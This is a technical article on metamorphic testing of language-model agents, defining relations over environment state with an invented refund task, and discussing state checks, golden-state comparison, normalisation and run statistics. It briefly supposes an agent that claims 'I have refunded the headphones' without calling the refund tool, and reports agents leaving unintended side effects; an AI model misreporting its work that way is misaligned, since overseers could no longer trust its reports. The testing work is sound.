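# Metamorphic relations over environment state for testing language-model agents

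## Metamorphic testing and the environments agents act in

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing several runs of the same program. A tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. The rule linking the change in input to the expected change in output, which may be no change, is called a metamorphic relation. Software engineers developed the method in the 1990s on programs that search lists, find routes and solve equations. Researchers now also apply it to language models and to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent's input includes the request and the files, database records, screens and clock it works with. A tester can change any of these and predict what should follow.

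### The oracle problem

An ordinary test needs a source of right answers, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists oracles such as formal specifications, earlier versions of the program and, as a last resort, a human being. Often none of these is available. Some programs are written precisely because nobody knows the answer. In other cases an oracle exists but takes too many resources to use. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), counts both situations as the oracle problem.

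Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits, and a tester wants to check its value for sin(1.2). The tester doesn't know the correct value, and a second program written to compute it may have faults of its own. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 1.2 and then on π − 1.2 (about 1.94) and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct value of either sine. The first run is the source test case and the second is the follow-up test case.

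A metamorphic relation has to involve at least two different inputs. The bound −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1 is a useful check, but it concerns one input at a time, so Chen and colleagues do not count it as a metamorphic relation. They also point out that how easily a tester finds a relation depends on how the specification describes the function. For example, sin(π − x) = sin(x) is easy to see when sine is defined as a ratio of sides in a triangle, but deriving it from the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − … takes difficult algebra.

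Agreement between the two runs is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of a fault. A broken program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sin(π − x) = sin(x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x). Checking it against a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, exposes the fault. Metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient conditions for correctness, so a tester uses several, preferably of different kinds. The 2018 review cites an experiment on six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The review also notes that most such experiments used small or medium-sized programs or stayed within one field.

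The expected relation between outputs need not be equality. In *Automated functional testing of online search services*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012) searched Google for the two words "leakless dearer" and got about 59 results. Outsiders could not check that number because they could not count the matching pages in Google's index. According to Google's help page, however, a search returned only pages that contained all the search terms, so adding a third word should never have increased the number of results. Adding "negative" increased it to about 169, which violated the expected relation.

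The researchers then looked for innocent explanations of the anomaly. They repeated the searches at once, in case the index had changed in between, and got the same anomaly. They paged through to the last results, in case the reported totals were rough estimates, and found 58 and 165 pages. Of the 165, 119 did not appear among the 58, although all of them should have. Google might have counted only pages above some threshold of relevance, with the extra word lifting more pages over it, but then violations should have been common, and they were rare. The one remaining innocent explanation, which the researchers thought unlikely, was that the two searches had reached servers holding different copies of the index. A tester who finds a violated relation knows that something is wrong but not where. Zhou, Xiang and Chen (2016), in *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment*, later extended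 the approach to large-scale studies of Google, Bing, Chinese Bing and Baidu.

### Origin

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced and named the method in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They saw it as wasteful that testers studied the test cases that exposed an error and ignored the ones that passed. They proposed using passed tests to build new ones. The tester assumes that the program still has a fault despite its correct output, asks what kind of fault that would be, and builds the next test from the passed test's input and output.

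One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch left to search. The program correctly reports 25 at position 6 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, so this test does not reveal its bug. When the search moves to the upper half, it starts one place too far along and skips an element. Searching for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the bug because the program finds neither.

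Another example in the report is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations cannot change the solution. The program solves one system of three equations correctly, but when the tester swaps the second and third equations, it reports that no solution exists. A badly initialised variable makes it pick the wrong row to work from. The more obvious check, substituting the answer back into the equations, might never have found the fault, since the first answer was correct.

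A third example, a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, shows the oracle problem clearly. On a large network, it is impractical to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. In 1998 Chen and colleagues presented their idea mainly as a way of choosing new tests, and noted that it also worked without an oracle. Testing without an oracle soon became the better-known use.

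Twenty years after metamorphic testing was introduced, the review by Chen and colleagues could cite faults it had found in software that others had tested heavily. It found new faults in three of the seven programs of the Siemens suite, small programs that testing researchers had used as a benchmark for two decades. Le and colleagues used it to find over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers (a compiler translates source code into code a machine can run). Their relation was very simple. They ran a program on some input, deleted the statements that this run never reached, and compiled the rest. On the same input, the trimmed program must behave as the original did. An earlier team, Tao and colleagues, had tested compilers with other metamorphic relations and found one fault in GCC and one in another compiler. Both teams used metamorphic testing, so the review attributes the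 difference largely to the choice of relation.

### Language models and agents

Language models make the oracle problem worse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, including Chen, give several reasons in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies. A question can have many acceptable answers. The same prompt can produce different answers, sometimes even under settings meant to prevent this. Developers also often state requirements broadly, such as that a model should be helpful or unbiased, and no program can check these directly. Metamorphic relations avoid some of these problems. For example, if a model labels "The movie is good" as positive, it should give the same label to "The movie is excellent", and the tester doesn't need to have labelled either sentence.

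With free text, though, the relation itself can introduce errors. A paraphrase can change a question's meaning, and two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that his group examined 937 apparent violations by hand and judged only about 62% of them genuine. He expects fewer false alarms where a program can check the output, as with code, which can be compiled and tested.

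Agents offer a similar opportunity because of how they work. A language model alone turns text into text, and a developer makes it an agent by putting it in a loop with an environment. A controlling program sends the model an instruction and a description of the available tools, for instance one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The model generates an action, which is text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program carries out the action and returns an observation, the part of the environment the agent sees at that step, such as a tool's reply, a screenshot, or the list of elements on a web page. The model receives the observation together with what came before and generates the next action. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or reaches a limit on steps. In ReAct, a version of this loop that Zheng and colleagues describe, the model alternates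 written reasoning with actions. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run.

The environment state is everything outside the model that the task depends on or that the agent can change, including files, database records, application settings, open pages and the clock. This extends the usual notion of a program's input and output only modestly. Barr and colleagues already count database contents and configuration settings, alongside the explicit input, among the things that can affect a test, and the state of a database afterwards among the things a tester can observe.

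A small invented task shows the parts together. A shop's database holds two orders by a customer named Lee.

| Order | Item | Price | Delivered | Days since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1042 | Headphones | 80.00 euros | 10 November 2026 | 24 |
| A-1043 | Keyboard | 45.00 euros | 20 October 2026 | 45 |

A policy file allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the clock reads 4 December 2026. The database stores only the delivery dates, so a tester calculated the last column from those dates and the clock. The agent's instruction is "Refund everything Lee can still return". The headphones are within the 30 days and the keyboard is not, so the only correct change to the environment is one refund of 80.00 euros on A-1042.

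A competent agent might look up Lee's orders, open the policy file, check the date, call the refund tool once and close with a short message. Another might read the policy first. Both trajectories are correct because they leave the shop's records as they should be. An agent that issues the right refund succeeds even if its closing message is clumsy, but one that writes "I have refunded the headphones" without calling the refund tool fails. The tester can therefore ignore the agent's messages and write a state check, a program that inspects the final environment state to determine whether the agent did the task correctly. Here the check would confirm that there is exactly one new refund, of 80.00 euros against A-1042, and that the other records and the policy file are unchanged.

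In their 1998 report, Chen, Cheung and Yiu ruled out follow-up tests that modify the database of a system in live use. Under that rule, an agent whose job is to modify a database can be tested only on a copy. Each run needs a fresh copy, because otherwise a refund issued in the first run would still be in the database when the second begins.

Chen and colleagues insist that metamorphic testing is useful even where an oracle exists, and the refund task, whose answer is easy to work out by hand, shows why. An agent that never opens the policy file and simply refunds the first order in the list would refund the headphones, 80.00 euros, and pass the state check. Its success is like the faulty binary search's success in finding 25. Distinguishing this agent from one that applied the policy requires a related task that changes something the careless agent ignores or wrongly relies on. The original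 is then the source task, and the altered version is the follow-up task.

### Where a tester can make a change

A tester who wants a follow-up task can alter the instruction, alter the environment state, or make a tool misbehave.

Testers of language models are used to changing the instruction, because a plain model's prompt is its whole input. They might reword "Refund everything Lee can still return" as "Please give Lee the money back for anything still within the return period". The correct refund stays the same if both wordings mean the same thing. If they don't, the test can raise a false alarm, as in text-based testing.

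Making a tool fail tests how an agent recovers. For example, the order lookup might return an error, or the refund tool might time out. The right next step can be unclear. After a timeout, retrying pays Lee twice if the refund already went through, but giving up leaves Lee unpaid if it didn't. The careful choice is to look up the order again before doing anything else, and the test designer has to specify whether stopping and reporting the problem also counts as correct.

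Metamorphic relations over environment state change the environment but keep the instruction's exact wording and leave the tools working. For example, the tester might rename the policy file, move the keyboard to the top of the list of orders, or change the date on the clock. The refund instruction gives no order number, date or time limit, so the agent has to get these from the environment, and editing the environment is a natural way to test whether it does. Although some edits leave the correct refund unchanged, others change it, and the tester can work out the new one from the policy and the dates, as for the original task.

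Research on metamorphic relations over environment state is young. The survey by Zheng and colleagues, covering work up to the end of April 2026, groups relations over agent actions, tool use and environment states in one category with dialogue systems. Terragni lists new relations for agentic systems as an open problem.

Testers need to distinguish carefully between a changed environment and a faulty tool. Renaming a tool that still works correctly changes the environment, because the agent can read the new name and use it. If order A-1042 is locked and the refund tool rejects writes to it, the environment has also changed and the tool is working correctly. If the tool reports a successful refund but writes nothing, the tool is faulty.

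## How a relation over environment state is defined and scored

In the refund task, renaming the policy file should not change Lee's refund, but moving the clock forward may make Lee ineligible for it. Before testing an agent with either change, a tester has to specify how the change affects the correct result, precisely enough for a program to check it.

### A pair of maps

Testers usually write a metamorphic relation as an implication. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the form Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, which means that whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between two inputs, the output relation Rₒ must hold between their outputs.

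An agent's input is the initial environment state s together with the instruction u, and its output is a final environment state. More than one final state may be correct, so let G(s, u) be the acceptable set, which contains every final state that counts as a correct completion (a tester has to decide, for example, whether a refund to a gift card belongs in it). A relation over environment state is then a pair of maps (g, h). The map g turns the source task into the follow-up task by changing s and, where needed, u. The map h translates the acceptable set. The relation holds when

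G(g(s, u)) = h(G(s, u)).

In words, the correct results of the changed task are exactly the correct results of the original task after translation.

Usually g leaves the instruction as it is, but it has to update an instruction that names something the tester changed. For example, if the tester renames the customer Lee to Park throughout the database, the instruction has to become "Refund everything Park can still return". Otherwise the agent would search for a customer who no longer exists.

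The equation is a claim about the task, not the agent, and the tester can get it wrong. Suppose a tester claims that moving the clock forward ten days leaves the correct refund unchanged. On 14 December the headphones are 34 days past delivery, so the claim is false, and an agent that rightly refuses the refund would look faulty. The tester should therefore check the equation before running the agent, by working out the correct refund in both versions. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), states that a program is incorrect if its inputs satisfy the input relation and its outputs violate the output relation. That conclusion follows only if the relation itself is correct.

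False relations are a real problem in text-based testing. The hand count that Terragni reports comes from a study by Cho and colleagues, who attributed most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on natural language and found no problem specific to language models. With a database and a written refund policy, a tester can often calculate whether a relation holds.

### Three types of relation

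We can divide a final state into what was there before the agent ran and what the agent changed. In the refund task, the shop's records and the policy file are there at the start, and a correct run adds one refund of 80.00 euros against order A-1042. The type of a relation depends on what h does to the agent's changes.

Suppose the tester adds an irrelevant file, a holiday rota, to the folder that holds the policy. Lee's refund doesn't change, but h has to add the rota to every acceptable final state. The source task had no rota, so none of its acceptable final states contains one. If h were the identity, the map that leaves everything as it is, the agent could finish the follow-up task correctly only by deleting the rota, which nobody asked it to do.

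More generally, write e for the edit that the tester makes to the initial state. In an invariance relation h is the same edit, applied to each final state:

G(e(s), u) = e(G(s, u)).

Making the edit and then doing the task produces the same final state as doing the task and then making the edit. The agent makes the same changes in both cases, and h only applies the edit to the final state.

Now suppose the tester changes the headphones' order number from A-1042 to B-7731 wherever it occurs. The edit e rewrites the order record, but it cannot change the refund record, which doesn't exist until the agent creates it. The map h must also change the number in the refund record, because the correct result is now a refund of 80.00 euros against B-7731. This is a relabelling relation, so a dictionary of old and new names is enough to compute h, and reversing the dictionary undoes it. The same holds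 for relations that change positions, dates or units.

For the third type, suppose the tester changes the keyboard's delivery date from 20 October to 20 November. The keyboard is now 14 days past delivery, so the correct result is two refunds, of 80.00 and 45.00 euros. A dictionary can't turn one refund into two, so the tester has to apply the 30-day rule again. The new result is still predictable, so this is an output-changing relation.

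An agent that ignores the environment can satisfy many invariance relations. The careless agent that refunds the first order in the list passes the relations involving the holiday rota and the new order number. It fails when the keyboard becomes returnable, because it still issues only one refund.

### Stored state, display, actions and clock

The refund examples so far mostly change stored state, meaning files, records and settings that persist until something alters them. The agent sees stored state only through observations. Gross and colleagues represent this with an observation function, which maps the full state to what the agent receives and may leave some of it out. A tester can change that function without changing the stored state, for example by listing the newest orders first or moving the refund button to the other side of the page. Then h has no state change to account for,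 and the final records should exactly match those of the source task. But if the application saves the sort order as a setting, the change is in stored state and h must include it.

A tester can also change the names and formats of actions. For example, the tester might rename the refund tool or have it take the amount in cents, so that the agent has to write 8000 instead of 80.00. A correct call still leaves a refund of 80.00 euros in the database, so the original state check works without changes.

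The clock needs separate treatment because it moves during the run and affects tasks whose instructions never mention it. The word "still" in Lee's instruction and the timestamp on any refund both depend on it. Moving the clock from 4 to 6 December leaves the headphones returnable but changes the date on the refund record, so this is a relabelling relation. If the clock is moved to 15 December instead, the headphones are 35 days past delivery and the correct result is no refund. The same kind of edit can therefore belong to different types of relation, depending on its size.

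*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update, proposes two relations that fit this scheme well. Reordering the tools in the list the agent receives should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. Reordering the documents the agent retrieves should not change the facts in its answer. Bhardwaj classes both as permutation relations.

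AgentAssay's other families are perturbation, composition and oracle relations, and they fit the (g, h) definition less well. Under one perturbation relation, a harder input should not produce a higher expected score. This constrains scores but gives no translation of a correct result. Composition relations apply to chains of agents. If the first agent's intermediate result is correct, the second should turn it into a correct final result with at least a set probability. The oracle family includes rules such as keeping an answer to 100 words. Such a rule concerns one output at a time, like the bound on the sine function, so it isn't a metamorphic relation on Chen and colleagues' definition. Another oracle relation does compare two runs, and requires that for tasks such as tidying data, applying the agent to its own output changes nothing more. The follow-up input then depends on the agent's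 first output, whereas g uses only the source task. Zheng and colleagues allow for follow-up inputs of this kind, but Cho and colleagues found them in only a handful of the 191 relations they collected from the literature.

### Side conditions

Few relations hold for every task, so a tester has to state when each one applies. In the refund task, the headphones were delivered 24 days ago, so the clock can move forward by up to six days without changing which order Lee can return. The limit depends on the order, so a generator of follow-up tasks has to compute it each time.

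A tester who renames an item must also update every reference to it. If a note in the folder still uses the policy file's old name, the agent may fail because of the broken reference. New names must be unique, since two orders with the same number could not be told apart. They must also carry no unintended meaning. Renaming the policy file "old-policy", for example, gives the agent a reason to disregard it.

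An addition is a distractor only if it does not affect the correct outcome. A second customer named Lee would make the instruction ambiguous, and a second policy file with a later date would make it unclear which policy applies. In both cases the acceptable set may have changed in a way that the tester did not write into h.

The agent must also still be able to find what it needs. Suppose a redesigned page shows one order at a time and has no button for the next. The database is unchanged, but an agent that works only through the page can't find the second order. A milder problem arises when the edit adds steps. If the agent has a limit of ten steps and the new layout needs twelve, the agent will fail because of the limit.

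### Combining two relations

Relations compose. If (g₁, h₁) and (g₂, h₂) both hold, applying g₁ and then g₂ gives

G(g₂(g₁(s, u))) = h₂(G(g₁(s, u))) = h₂(h₁(G(s, u))).

The first step applies the second relation to the task that g₁ produced, and the last step applies the first relation to the original task. Two invariance relations combine into an invariance relation, and an invariance relation and a relabelling relation combine into a relabelling relation. Adding an output-changing relation usually makes the combined relation output-changing, but a second change can cancel the first, as when a tester moves a delivery date and then moves it back.

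The derivation works only if the second relation holds for the task that the first one produced. Gross and colleagues describe generating a sequence of follow-up cases by applying one transformation repeatedly. In the refund task, this can fail at the second application. Moving the clock forward four days is safe, since the headphones are then 28 days past delivery. Moving it forward four more days puts them at 32 days, and they no longer qualify for a refund.

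Combining changes also makes failures harder to explain. If an agent fails after a tester has renamed the policy file, changed the sequence of the orders and added a rota, the tester can't tell from the result alone which change was responsible. To find out, the tester also has to run each change separately.

### Two verdicts

After running the agent on both versions, the tester needs a rule for judging the runs. The simplest rule, which needs no answer key, is to translate the final state of the source run with h and compare it with the final state of the follow-up run. Any difference is a violation. This works for invariance and relabelling relations, because their h applies to wrong results as well as right ones. It makes little sense for output-changing relations, where h describes how the correct result changes but not how a wrong one would.

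Comparing final states passes an agent that makes the same mistake in both runs, just as the sine relations passed the program that always returned 0. An agent that ignores the time limit refunds both of Lee's orders, 125.00 euros in all, and does the same after the tester renames the policy file. The two final states match after translation, so the pair passes. Zheng and colleagues point out the same weakness in checks for invented facts, where a model that repeats one false claim under every wording is consistent. Comparison can also fail correct runs. If the policy allows either a card refund or a gift card and the agent chooses differently in the two runs, both are correct but the states differ.

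The alternative is to translate the state check and score each run against its own version. The source task's check requires one refund of 80.00 euros against A-1042. After the renumbering, the follow-up check requires the same refund against B-7731. After the rota is added, it also requires the rota to be present with its contents intact. If the tester instead deleted the rota from the final state and reused the old check, an agent that had overwritten the rota would pass.

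The translated check requires an answer key for the source task, while comparison does not. Cho and colleagues measured the effect of doing without an answer key in text-based testing. They ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three language models, and on average 18% of the tests failed. A labelled answer key found more faults than the metamorphic comparisons did, although 11% of failures were found only by the comparisons. Agent testers can get much of the benefit of an answer key without labelling follow-up tasks by hand, because many agent tasks already come with a state check and h extends that check to every follow-up task.

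Neither verdict covers how the agent reached the final state. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent landing a simulated spaceship, which should use more thrust if the tester increases gravity. A check for a safe landing wouldn't test this relation directly, because the relation concerns the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT, a method that tests agents planning actions in a simulated physical setting by comparing the cost of their trajectories. It reports a violation when a changed scene leads the agent to a lower-cost route than the one it chose originally. The agent can complete both tasks even though it planned the first one badly.

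### Why single pairs are not enough

Agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose an agent solves the refund task in 80% of runs, and renaming the policy file does not affect its success rate, so it also solves the follow-up task in 80% of runs. If the tester runs each version once, independently, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Source run | Follow-up run | Probability |
|---|---|---|
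| Correct | Correct | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

The agent's two results differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, even though the renaming has no effect. A tester who counted each difference as a violation would report a fault in all of these pairs.

The figure assumes that the agent has an 80% chance of success on each task. An agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two also has a success rate of 80%, but its paired runs never disagree in this way. The tester can measure how much disagreement is ordinary for a given agent by running the source task twice and comparing the results.

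Counting disagreements doesn't work well even with many pairs. If the agent succeeds with probability p on the source task and q on the follow-up task, the runs disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p = 0.8, a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.6 raises disagreement only from 32% to 44%. With p = 0.5, the disagreement rate is 50% whatever q is, so an agent that always fails the follow-up task has the same rate as one the change didn't affect.

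The direction of the disagreements matters, and the success drop measures it. The success drop is the share of pairs in which only the source run succeeds minus the share in which only the follow-up run succeeds, which is p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q. The tester can estimate it by running both versions of each task repeatedly and subtracting the follow-up success rate from the source success rate. Using the same tasks for both prevents differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of the change.

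AgentAssay includes a formula for the number of runs this takes. Bhardwaj uses it to compare an old and a new version of an agent, but it also works for two versions of a task. To detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% with 90% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs 317 runs of each version. Bhardwaj's worked example gives about 109 runs for an agent that should succeed 90% of the time, but the formula it refers to gives 190 for those values, so 109 looks like an error. At 100 runs each, a suite of 50 test scenarios takes 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex tasks on the most capable models.

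Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. A test passes if the whole confidence interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because its interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The same 90% success rate over 200 runs gives an interval from about 85.3% to 93.5%, so the agent passes. AgentAssay can also stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models and three scenarios.

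Bhardwaj also proposes using a relation's violation rate as a warning sign, since a clear rise after an update probably means the agent has got worse. The arithmetic above shows that this can fail when the tester finds violations by comparing runs. If an update cut the agent's success rate from 80% to 10% on both versions of a task, disagreement over success would fall from 32% to 18%, wrongly suggesting that the agent had improved. The success rates on the source and follow-up tasks would reveal the problem.

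### Relations that change only the text

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) judges agents by final state but changes only their instructions. Gupta defines a task as a description, an initial state, a set of tools and a verifier that checks the final state and also reads the initial state. An "action metamorphic relation" is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the task description and ψ gives the expected relation between final states. ψ is usually the identity. In the notation used here, g changes u and leaves s alone, so there is no edit to s for h to carry over.

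Gupta's relations replace words with synonyms, paraphrase, switch between active and passive voice, reorder constraints, split or merge instructions, insert irrelevant remarks or corrections, and rewrite dates. One date relation edits only text but still depends on the environment. Replacing "2024-01-15" with "tomorrow" preserves the task only if the environment's date is 14 January 2024.

As written, Gupta's condition requires the verifier to return the same verdict for both final states, so two failures satisfy it. The experiments avoid this problem by reporting success rates. They used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. Each combination ran twice, with and without injected tool faults,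 at three levels of rewording. With a separate experiment on tool faults, the total was 1,280 runs.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.88% on the original wording to 88.12% at the strongest level, or from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs per level. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 3 to 14 percentage points, but it is probably wider because the runs cover only 20 tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95% to 88.75%. Gupta attributes the fall to brittleness under paraphrasing, but the experiment can't isolate that effect because the levels are cumulative. The lighter level introduced synonyms, different date formats and reordering, and the strongest level added paraphrases, irrelevant remarks and corrections. Gupta reports that the steepest fall had already occurred at the lighter level.

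In one of the travel tasks in Gupta's ReliabilityBench, the agent must book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database lists one flight at 500 and another at 300. Swapping the two prices would make the other flight correct without changing the request. This would be an output-changing relation over stored state, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, go further from environment state. Despite the title, their agents have no files or tools, and the problem statement is the whole input. They gave seven models 19 reasoning problems from fields such as physics and economics, and altered each problem in eight ways:

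- leaving it unchanged (identity);
- paraphrasing it;
- reordering its facts;
- expanding it with explanation;
- contracting it to essentials;
- framing it as academic work;
- framing it as a business problem;
- adding a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception.

Identity is a useful control because it measures ordinary variation between runs. But each model answered each version of a problem only once, at temperature 0.7, which makes its output partly random. One extra run per problem gives at best a rough idea of the noise.

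The scoring differs even more from a state check. De Zarzà and colleagues converted each solution and a reference solution into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and scored the solution by how similar the two vectors were. They called a response stable if its score changed by less than 0.05. By this measure, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of responses stable, and gpt-oss-20b was the least, with 27.0%. However, similarity to a reference is a poor measure of correctness. "Refund the headphones, 80.00 euros" and "Refund the keyboard, 45.00 euros" are similar sentences, but carrying them out would leave a shop's database in different states.

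The paper's results give mixed support to its main conclusion that larger models are less robust. The two Qwen3 models fit this conclusion, but gpt-oss-120b was stable in 64.5% of responses, far more often than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger Hermes model was also stable more often than the smaller one, although its scores changed more on average.

The added contrast also lowered every model's average score, by 0.088 to 0.449. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this change does not strictly preserve meaning, and describe it as a control. If the contrast changed what counts as a good answer, the models were right to respond differently, and a lower similarity to the old reference solution does not show that they made a mistake.

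## Which final states count as the same outcome

A state check is a program, so a tester has to write the set of acceptable final states as rules it can apply. Rules that admit too few states fail agents that did the task correctly, and rules that admit too many pass agents that did damage. A follow-up task's check inherits these errors from the source task's check, and the tester can then mistake them for an effect of the change they made.

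### Judging the steps, or only the expected change

Requiring an agent to repeat one correct trajectory would fail some acceptable runs. In the refund task, it would fail an agent that reads the policy earlier than the reference trajectory does, and one that mistypes an order number, gets an error and corrects it. Metamorphic relations make this problem worse, because a changed environment often calls for a different sequence of actions. For example, after the tester adds a holiday rota to the policy folder, a careful agent might open one more file than before.

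Strictness makes more sense for the steps that change the environment. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) separated these steps from the others in agents' trajectories on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in an environment-changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92%. This partly follows from how τ-bench judges success, which is mainly by the final database, and only those steps can alter it.

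In some tasks, how the agent reaches its answer matters as well as the answer itself. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, gives the example of deciding whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that relies on a report from 12 March may give the right answer for an invalid reason. Flynt's tool checks which documents the agent opened against rules on access and dates, without prescribing an order of steps. In one case study, two language models acting as judges scored a response at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on.

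A check can also be too narrow if it looks only for the change the instruction requests. For example, a check that only searches the shop's database for a refund of 80.00 euros against A-1042 would pass an agent that also refunds the keyboard or deletes the policy file.

Side effects like these are common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, bank IT support and consulting support. The agent talks to a simulated user and works on the company's records through tools. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 43% had unintended extra effects, such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated ones, 25% were missing an expected effect, and 78% had a wrong value in a field. These categories overlap, so the figures don't show in how many attempts the agent made the right change and then did something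 extra.

Tool calls and closing messages are poor substitutes for checking the final state. In 81% of the failed attempts, the agent ended the conversation cleanly and made at least one state-changing call. In 67%, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error.

### Comparing with a golden state

The simplest check of the whole environment compares its final state with a golden state, a stored example of a correct result. The task's author usually produces the golden state by running a reference sequence of tool calls on a fresh copy of the environment. τ-bench uses this method, which *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation. A run succeeds if it ends in a state equivalent to the golden state, whatever tool calls the agent made.

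τ-bench compares large databases quickly by hashing each table the agent can change. A hash is a short code calculated from the table's contents, and in practice different contents give different codes. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025), the reward requires the hashes to match and, when the task requires it, the agent's messages to include certain information. According to *A Matter of TASTE*, the main reward for most tasks leaves out additional checks on actions and communication.

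Golden-state comparison catches side effects without a separate rule, because every record has to match. An agent that refunds both of Lee's orders fails even if the author never thought of that mistake. The method's weakness is that it accepts only one result.

Thinkingbox compares the final state with a golden state in all 507 tasks and reports the fields that differ. Li and colleagues excluded workflows with several defensible outcomes, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle them. In 477 tasks, the agent's final message doesn't affect the verdict, so an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false can pass. In the other 30, a language model also gives a yes-or-no judgement of the message, for example on whether the agent disclosed confidential information about a hotel.

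Each model attempted every Thinkingbox task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, and passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks, but it failed all 20 on 106 others. Repeated failure can mean that the golden state is wrong. However, Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it reached the golden state at least once on at least 75 of the 106. Those golden states are possible to reach, though they may still be incorrect.

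AppWorld is a benchmark that places coding agents in a simulated world of apps and people. According to Li and colleagues, its state-based tests accept alternative solutions while still detecting collateral changes.

### Normalising before comparing

Two correct runs rarely leave identical databases. The refund tool may give each refund a new ID and record the time, and agents word their notes differently. One remedy is to remove the variation at its source. Thinkingbox fixes the time at which each task takes place and restores the same starting state before every attempt. Another is normalisation, which means rewriting both final states in a standard form before comparing them. For the refund task, the procedure could be:

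1. Delete timestamps that the system wrote during the run.
2. Delete fields that the task leaves to the agent, such as the note on a refund.
3. Write numbers, dates and text in one format, so that 80 and 80.00 become the same.
4. Replace each ID that the system generated during the run with a label built from the rest of its record, wherever the ID appears.
5. Sort lists whose order has no meaning, keeping any duplicates.

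The tester then checks whether the two results are exactly equal. In the table, the first row is the golden state and the others are possible runs.

| Refund records before normalisation | After normalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-501, A-1042, 80.00, 10:02, "Within return period" | A-1042: 80.00 | Golden state |
| R-733, A-1042, 80, 10:09, "Headphones sent back" | A-1042: 80.00 | Equal |
| R-501, A-1042, 50.00, 10:02, "Part one"; R-502, A-1042, 30.00, 10:03, "Part two" | A-1042: 30.00; A-1042: 50.00 | Different |
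| R-501, A-1042, 80.00, 10:02, "Headphones"; R-502, A-1043, 45.00, 10:03, "Keyboard" | A-1042: 80.00; A-1043: 45.00 | Different |

The run in the second row made the refund recorded in the golden state, and normalisation removes the differences in ID, time and note. The run in the last row is an error because the keyboard had been delivered 45 days earlier.

With the split refund, Lee still receives 80.00 euros, but the shop might pay two card fees, or its accounts might allow only one refund per order. If the policy doesn't address this, the task's author has to decide whether the split belongs in the acceptable set, preferably before seeing what any agent does. The state check described earlier requires exactly one new refund, so it rejects the split. To accept it, the author can add a step that totals the refunds for each order.

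Mistakes in normalisation can hide real errors. If the last step removed duplicates, two refunds of 80.00 euros against A-1042 would look like one, and an agent that paid Lee twice would pass. Deleting the note also prevents the check from detecting an agent that copies Lee's card number into it. A separate rule can search the note for card numbers without requiring any particular wording.

The tester should also keep every value that the relation changes. Order numbers are IDs, but the system didn't generate them during the run. If normalisation deleted them, an agent that refunded the wrong order could pass whenever the amounts matched. For a follow-up task, the tester can apply the map h to the golden state and then normalise it the same way as the agent's result.

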